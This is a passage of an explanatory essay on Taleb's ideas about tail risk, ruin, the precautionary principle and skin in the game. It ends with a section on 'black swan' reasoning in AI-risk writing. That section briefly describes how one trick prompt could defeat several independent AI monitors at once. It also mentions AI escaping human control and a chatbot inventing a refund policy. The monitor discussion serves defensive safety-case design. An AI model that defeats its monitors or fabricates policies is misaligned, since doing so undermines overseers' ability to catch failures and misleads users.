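| January 2006 to May 2020 | 9.4% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| January 2006 to December 2019 | 8.9% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

Edesess concluded that Taleb was right. The strategy did better than the mix of stocks and bonds in both periods, but it did better than stocks alone only in the period that included the crash of 2020, even though both periods included the crash of 2008. Edesess also warned that few people trade these options, so their price would rise if many investors copied the strategy.

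AQR's warning about slow losses proved relevant in 2022, when stocks fell gradually. Most tail-risk strategies did not pay out that year, according to Bloomberg News' *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds*. In *Tail Risk Hedging*, AQR prefers trend following, which buys assets that have been rising and sells those that have been falling. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) combines the two methods in one portfolio, using puts for sudden crashes and trend following for long declines. AQR sells trend-following strategies and Taleb advises a fund that buys puts for its clients, so both have a financial interest in the methods they favor.

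The dispute shows how hard it is to do without forecasts altogether. Whether a put is worth buying depends on its price and on how often crashes come, and Taleb says people cannot estimate the frequency of crashes well. The case for buying one is stronger when the investor could never recover from the uninsured loss.

### Ruin and repeated risks

Taleb calls such a loss ruin. In *Skin in the Game*, he contrasts 100 people who each gamble once with one person who gambles 100 times. If each round carries a 1% chance of losing everything, about one of the 100 people will go broke. The single gambler's chance of surviving all 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of ruin.

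An average across many people can hide this. Suppose every round that does not end in ruin increases the player's money by 5%. The expected gain is then 3.95% a round (0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395). If a huge crowd played 100 rounds, its average wealth would be about 48 times the starting amount. But 63% of the players would have nothing, and the other 37% would have about 132 times what they started with.

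In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) extend this reasoning to whole societies. They point out that if a small risk of ruin seems reasonable once, the same argument will justify taking it again, and repeating the risk makes ruin almost certain. They conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

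That conclusion is too strong to guide particular decisions. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of ruin takes about 6,900 years to reach one half. The result also requires that the risk does not shrink quickly. If the risk is 1% in the first round and halves in each later round, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2%. A society that learns to make a technology safer may therefore be able to use it indefinitely.

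### When the burden of proof shifts

Ordinarily, people who want to stop an activity have to show that it is harmful. Taleb and colleagues would reverse this burden of proof for a narrow class of actions, those whose possible harm is both systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole system, and irreversible, as with human extinction. Supporters of such an action would have to show with near certainty that it is safe. For everything else, including crossing the road, Taleb and colleagues accept the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

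They argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, outweighs any finite benefit. They therefore treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, and say that people who distrust climate models should want stricter climate policy, because less reliable models make disaster harder to rule out.

Treating extinction as an infinite harm can make policies impossible to compare. If a new technology and a ban on it each carry some tiny chance of extinction, both have infinite expected harm. Taleb and colleagues dismiss everyday risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, but this track record doesn't help to compare two new policies. The sceptics' blog The NESS (2014) agrees that tolerance for risks to civilisation should be close to zero, but would still allow a trillion-to-one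 risk in a contrived case. It also objects to treating every permanent harm as infinite.

Taleb and colleagues do not apply the principle to small-scale nuclear power. An accident can be terrible, but it is local, and researchers have studied the risks extensively. They would invoke the principle if nuclear power grew so large that its dangers were no longer local.

They do apply it to genetically modified (GM) crops, for several reasons. The crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers grow them over huge areas, and in 2014 they made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. In traditional breeding, changes spread slowly and harmful ones tend to die out locally, whereas an engineered variety can reach much of the food supply before anyone notices a problem. They compare the argument that GM crops could prevent hunger to urging poor people to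 play Russian roulette for money. They say vitamin supplements in ordinary food are an alternative to "golden rice", a GM variety meant to reduce vitamin A deficiency.

Critics attacked both the biology and the evidence. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) argues that "GMO" is not a meaningful category. Ropeik, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, accepts the logic about ruin but calls its application to GM crops largely speculation. He adds that none of the studies Taleb and colleagues cite points to ruin on the scale their argument requires.

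When the biologist Trevor Charles criticised the paper, Taleb, Read and colleagues answered in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) that their analysis did not rest on biological data. They had already compared demands for biological expertise to asking a carpenter about roulette because the wheel is made of wood. Gelman (2015) liked this reply and said he was "generally sympathetic" to Taleb's perspective.

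The comparison works only once the odds and the stakes are clear. Probability theory shows what follows if a crop could cause irreversible global harm, but whether it could is largely a question for biologists. Taleb and colleagues give good reasons to think that modified genes can spread, but they say much less about how the spread would lead to ruin, which their principle also requires them to show. Their worry about planting one variety everywhere is better supported, since a single disease can destroy such a crop, but it also applies to conventional crops, including the potatoes in the nineteenth-century famine they use as an illustration.

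### The coronavirus note of January 2020

A new infectious disease fits the principle more easily, because nobody doubts that it can spread. On January 26, 2020, four days before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) warned about the coronavirus from Wuhan in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*. China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people, but cases had already appeared in many countries. Norman and colleagues described the outbreak as an extreme fat-tailed process, made worse by increased global connectivity, and called for limits on travel while little was known about the virus.

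This followed the 2014 paper's advice to favor barriers that stop a shock from spreading over more complicated interventions. Acting early also means there are fewer infections to contain. If infections double every five days, a 30-day delay multiplies them by 64. The restrictions would have been costly, but governments could have lifted them if the virus had turned out to be mild.

Covid-19 did not threaten human extinction, so in hindsight it did not meet the strictest condition in the 2014 paper. But Norman and colleagues had to decide before anyone knew how deadly it was, and the case for temporary limits on travel does not require the potential harm to be infinite. The pandemic was also not a Black Swan to those who had warned of it, as Bar-Yam says in The Currency's *Yaneer Bar-Yam: black swans are not predictable, this event was predictable*.

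### Skin in the game

Precaution limits what people may do to everyone else, but for smaller harms Taleb relies on making decision-makers share the losses they cause. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) propose that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. Their model is a law of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, under which a builder was put to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows the weak points better than any inspector. Taleb and Sandis accept financial penalties as a substitute for literal retaliation.

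Bank bonuses break the rule, because bankers receive a share of the profits in good years but pay no "reverse bonus" in bad ones. Suppose a trader's strategy has a 95% chance each year of making $10 million and a 5% chance of losing $300 million. The bank's expected result is

0.95 × $10 million − 0.05 × $300 million = −$5.5 million.

A trader who receives 10% of profits and bears none of the losses can expect to make $950,000 a year from this strategy. A trader who also had to pay 10% of the losses would expect to lose $550,000 a year, and would refuse the trade if they understood the odds. The bank might not discover the problem for years, because the strategy makes money 19 years out of 20.

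Taleb and Sandis expect the rule to discourage people from hiding risks they know about, and to gradually remove those who take bad risks without knowing it. Dangerous drivers eventually crash and stop endangering others, while a forecaster who loses nothing by being wrong can continue indefinitely. Taleb and Sandis therefore advise forecasters to tell people "what you have in your portfolio" instead of offering their opinions.

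Tetlock and his co-authors later challenged Taleb to disclose the results of his tail-hedging strategies. Taleb's reply, *The Probability Conflation* (2023), says that a trading record cannot settle a mathematical argument about yes-or-no forecasts and may hide tail risks. The reply is right about the mathematics, but it is awkward coming from Taleb, who tells other forecasters to reveal their holdings.

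Sharing losses does not deter people who underestimate the risk. If the trader in the example believed that the chance of the large loss was 1%, paying 10% of the losses would still leave an expected gain of $690,000 a year. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge in a footnote that overconfident chief executives may invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. They call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The rule also fails when the penalty is more than a person can pay. The trader's share of a $300 million loss would be $30 million, which might be far more than all the bonuses the trader has received.

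Removing reckless people makes a system safer only if others survive their mistakes. A crash that kills a reckless driver can make the roads safer, but an error that kills everyone leaves nobody to benefit. Someone who risks human extinction already stands to lose their own life, so a further penalty can't add much deterrence, and nobody would be left to impose it. Taleb and Sandis make their skin-in-the-game rule stricter for systemic risks, saying that certain people should never be allowed to make some decisions.

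## Black swan language in writing about AI risk, 2008 to 2026

Writers on global catastrophes took up Taleb's term before *The Black Swan* came out in 2007. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft of a chapter published in 2008, has a section on Black Swans. Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI elsewhere in the same book, described them as an especially difficult case of fat tails. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so he expected people to underestimate that risk too. He also argued that hindsight leads people to prepare too narrowly for the last surprise. After the September 11 attacks, for example, the US aviation regulator banned box-cutters from aircraft, which guards against a repeat but does little about the next surprise.

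Machine-learning researchers applied the term to the systems they build. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, lists Black Swans as a problem of robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working in unusual conditions. Driverless cars still failed in rare road situations, even after training on petabytes of driving data. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI to handle rare events better than people do, since people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19.

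The term reached law with an article on "algorithmic black swans" by Kolt (2024), who uses it for large-scale harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the manipulation of politics. Kolt argues that AI companies have little incentive to prevent these harms because they would bear little of the cost, which is the problem Taleb's skin-in-the-game rule addresses. The article recommends that regulators:

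- try to anticipate large-scale harm
- use several unrelated methods, so that they do not all fail together
- choose methods that can grow with the technology
- keep testing new methods
- give worst cases more weight when comparing costs and benefits

This advice is close to Taleb's, but the examples fit his definition less well. Kolt counts Covid-19 as a black swan, although people had warned of such a pandemic. Researchers had already described several of the AI dangers in the article, including the use of drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons.

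### Surprises, rare inputs and fat tails

Writers on AI use "black swan" for an event nobody foresaw, for a rare input that makes a system fail, and for a loss from a fat-tailed distribution. These can occur together, but they call for different precautions.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "black swan" to mean a rare input. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and rare inputs make it hard to write because testing may miss them. If one input in a million triggers a failure, 100,000 tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, but 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures. Testers may know that such inputs exist, so the failure need not surprise them.

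Clymer and colleagues borrow a remedy from engineering. A car with independent brakes can still stop if one cable snaps. Similarly, two AI monitors could check the work of another AI system, so that all three would have to fail before anything went badly wrong. If each fails independently once in 1,000 tasks, all three fail together once in a billion. But if one trick prompt defeats all three, and users enter it once in 10,000 tasks, joint failures become 100,000 times as common. Clymer and colleagues therefore focus on finding causes that could make several systems fail at once.

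Taleb distinguishes how surprising an event is from how large it is. When Walker asked how to recognise Extremistan before a Black Swan has occurred, Taleb asked to say "extreme deviation" instead. Under a fat-tailed model, he said, "nothing can surprise you", because both quiet periods and huge deviations are consistent with it. An insurer that uses such a model could suffer a record loss without experiencing a Black Swan. LessWrong's *Black Swans*, a reference page on a forum where many people discuss AI risk, uses the term more loosely, for any high-impact event that is hard to predict, even a fairly probable one, and also for an event that a model leaves out.

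### Two formal definitions

Researchers have also tried to define black swans mathematically. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that black swans can occur in a world that never changes, if people misjudge both how bad an event is and how likely it is. They describe the world as a set of situations, with actions that lead from one to another and a reward for each action in each situation. Let R be the true reward, which is negative for a loss, and u(R) the reward as a person perceives it. Let P be the true probability. An action in a given situation is a black swan if

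R − u(R) < −C, and 0 < P < ε, while the person perceives the probability as zero,

where C is a large number and ε a small one.

For example, suppose a gamble has a 99.5% chance of winning $2 and a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000. A gambler thinks the loss would be only $100 and could never happen. The gap between the true and perceived loss is $900, so the gamble meets the definition if C is $500 and ε is 1%. The gambler expects to win $2, but the true expected result is a loss of $3.01 (0.995 × 2 − 0.005 × 1,000).

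Lee and colleagues prove that such misperceptions cannot change the best choice in a one-step problem, because each action has a fixed reward and the distortion keeps the rewards in the same order. With three situations and two steps, as in the gamble, the best choice can change. They also prove that if the person goes on misperceiving the data, more data does not close the gap between the perceived and the real value of a strategy, a problem similar to the turkey's.

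This definition keeps Taleb's point that a Black Swan depends on the observer, but drops the explanations people construct afterwards. It covers only losses, so it leaves out good Black Swans. It also excludes some cases Taleb would include. Someone who correctly imagines the destruction of a city but thinks it impossible has misjudged only the probability, so R − u(R) is zero and the event does not qualify.

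Their main example is the 2008 bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers. They say that only investors' perceptions of the bank changed in its last 72 hours. But a bank depends on borrowed money, so a loss of confidence among its lenders changes its real situation too. The case is therefore weak evidence that black swans can occur in an unchanging world.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, define a black swan by its cost to the decision-maker. Their "robustness gap" at time t is

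Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(π†),

where V is the expected value of a strategy in the real world, π* is the best strategy, and π† is the one that looks best to the agent at that time. A black swan occurs when the gap is large. In the example, refusing the gamble is worth $0 and accepting it is worth −$3.01, so the gap is $3.01 each time the gambler plays.

The formula leaves out rarity as well as hindsight, although Jin and Lee have rare disasters in mind. A commuter who takes a slightly slower road every day for 40 years could build up a large gap without any unusual event. Jin and Lee also claim that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. Their theorem shows that somebody could misperceive any sufficiently complex environment badly enough to choose a disastrous strategy, but not that a particular AI system will do so.

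They recommend exposing AI systems to unusual conditions in simulations or small trials, where failures are recoverable, so that the gap shrinks over time. They call this antifragile, although the approach depends on developers learning the right lesson from each failure. They add in a footnote that many black swans become "merely rare events" once people partly understand them.

### Catastrophes that people have warned of

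People have warned for decades that AI might escape human control, so it is unclear whether such a catastrophe could count as a Black Swan. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have happened. Loss of control over AI is in the second group. By Taleb's definition, it could be a Black Swan for a government that dismissed the warnings, but not for people who took them seriously. The label would describe what the government believed and would not excuse it for ignoring the warnings.

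A warning can also be so vague that people who expect "an AI disaster" may still be surprised by the form it takes. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. They point to a US government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. This process can identify events that nobody had considered, but it cannot show how many others remain.

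Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

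Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. An underestimate alone does not make a result a Black Swan, because a forecaster whose best guess was 32% may still have thought 94% possible. Showing otherwise would require the forecaster's full probability distribution.

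### Whether AI harm is fat-tailed

Surprise depends on the observer, but data can partly answer whether harm from AI belongs to Extremistan. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps. Three people also scored a sample of 519 answers.

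Wang found that models with the same error rate could differ greatly in how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of the questions wrong. At the severe end of the scale, however, the number of errors fell by a factor of about 4.5 with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by a factor of about 13 for Ministral-14B. None of the 21 models fitted a pure power law, though for 17 of them a curve other than a simple exponential fitted best.

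Wang then used errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 models and too high for none. Wang traces the low predictions to the questions, although they look like the kind of error Taleb warns about. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and the slope of the curve hardly changed.

The study cannot settle whether harm is fat-tailed because its scale caps each error's score at 4. If 1,000 errors have an average score of 1, the worst possible error contributes only 0.4% of the total. No single score can dominate, so the scores belong to Mediocristan however much harm the errors caused. Two fabrications can both score 4, even if a reader notices one immediately and the other leads a doctor to give a fatal dose. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale cannot support claims about the extreme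 tail.

The answer depends on how severity converts into harm, which the study did not measure. If harm in dollars grows tenfold with each point of severity, an error of severity m causes harm H = 10^m. If the number of errors at or above m also falls as 10^(−bm), the chance that harm exceeds h falls as h^(−b), a power law with tail exponent b. For DeepSeek-V3.2, b is 0.655, so mean harm would be infinite if severity had no upper limit. If harm grew only about threefold with each point (H = 10^(m/2)), the exponent would be 1.31 and the mean would be finite.

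Studies of financial losses avoid this problem. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues examined insurance claims from more than 150 cyber incidents that each affected several organisations. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss and found a power law plausible. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to an exponent between 0.7 and 0.85. They estimate that losses of $100 billion to $250 billion would occur about once in 206 years. The claims cover cyber incidents in general, so they are limited evidence about harm from AI, but AI failures could spread through the same shared software.

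Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see signs that the tail of AI losses is growing. The worst incidents went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. These examples do not establish a fatter tail, because heavier use alone tends to raise the largest loss. If losses followed a power law with an exponent of 2, a hundredfold increase in use would make the largest loss about 10 times as large, even if each use were no more dangerous. The company Trout works for insures AI risks, so it has an interest in demand for such insurance.

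Trout and colleagues' evidence on concentration is stronger because it includes a mechanism. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer could not assume that its customers' losses are independent. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. That limits what insurers can lose, as Taleb recommends in the fourth quadrant, but leaves their customers exposed.

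### Taleb on precaution and AI

Taleb saw no case for applying his precautionary principle to AI when he spoke to Walker, apparently in 2024. He said that robots could not even climb stairs and that people could shut down a computer. Walker replied that AI able to automate AI research might improve itself and then help solve robotics. "Let's see if it can do that," Taleb answered. He said that if it could, people should worry and impose constraints, but that they could not constrain research ahead of time.

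This seems more relaxed than his 2014 paper, which would require near certainty of safety where harm could be systemic and irreversible. Taleb partly reconciles the two by separating research from release. He opposes growing genetically modified crops in the open but does not oppose studying them. He also did not accept that AI had a plausible route to systemic harm.

Waiting to see whether AI can automate AI research is reasonable if there will still be time to act once it can. In January 2020, Taleb and his co-authors did not wait for more evidence about the coronavirus, because infections multiply. The same reasoning would apply to AI if each improvement made the next one come sooner.

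Taleb's 2026 warnings about AI shares concern financial risk, and share prices could rise or collapse whether or not AI systems are safe. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* reports his view that the stock market depended too heavily on a few AI companies, that some software companies might go bankrupt, and that investors should buy protection against a crash.

### Predicting the wheel

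In *The Black Swan*, Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker who must forecast the future for the tribe's chief planner. A forecast that leaves out the wheel will miss most of what matters. But anyone who can describe a wheel already knows how to build one, so predicting the invention comes close to making it.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi uses similar reasoning against the claim that AI will probably become smarter than humans by 2030. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) transcribes a video in which Hattiangadi says that the claim relies on machines improving themselves, and that nobody can specify the operations this would require, because anyone who could would already have built such a machine. Hattiangadi concludes that the premise is speculative and that there is no rational basis for concern about it. The argument covers only AI smarter than humans,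 and Hattiangadi treats accidents and human misuse of AI as separate scenarios.

Häggström, who works at the same Stockholm institute, likes Taleb's passage but reads it as a call for humility about predictions. He objects that Hattiangadi's argument would apply to every technology that does not yet exist. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that by Hattiangadi's standard, the 1939 letter in which Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons would also have lacked a rational basis. He adds that people usually learn from failed inventions, but might not survive a failure with superintelligent AI.

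The nuclear example shows that a danger can deserve attention before anyone knows how to build the technology. It does not show how often such warnings prove right, because Häggström chose a famous success and many other imagined technologies never appeared. Hattiangadi has a stronger case in asking for evidence behind a date such as 2030. Häggström agrees that evidence is needed and refers readers to technical research on self-improving AI.

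Forecasting what a technology will do is also easier than describing how it will work. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey forecast the 2025 FrontierMath result to within one percentage point without needing a design for the model that would achieve it.
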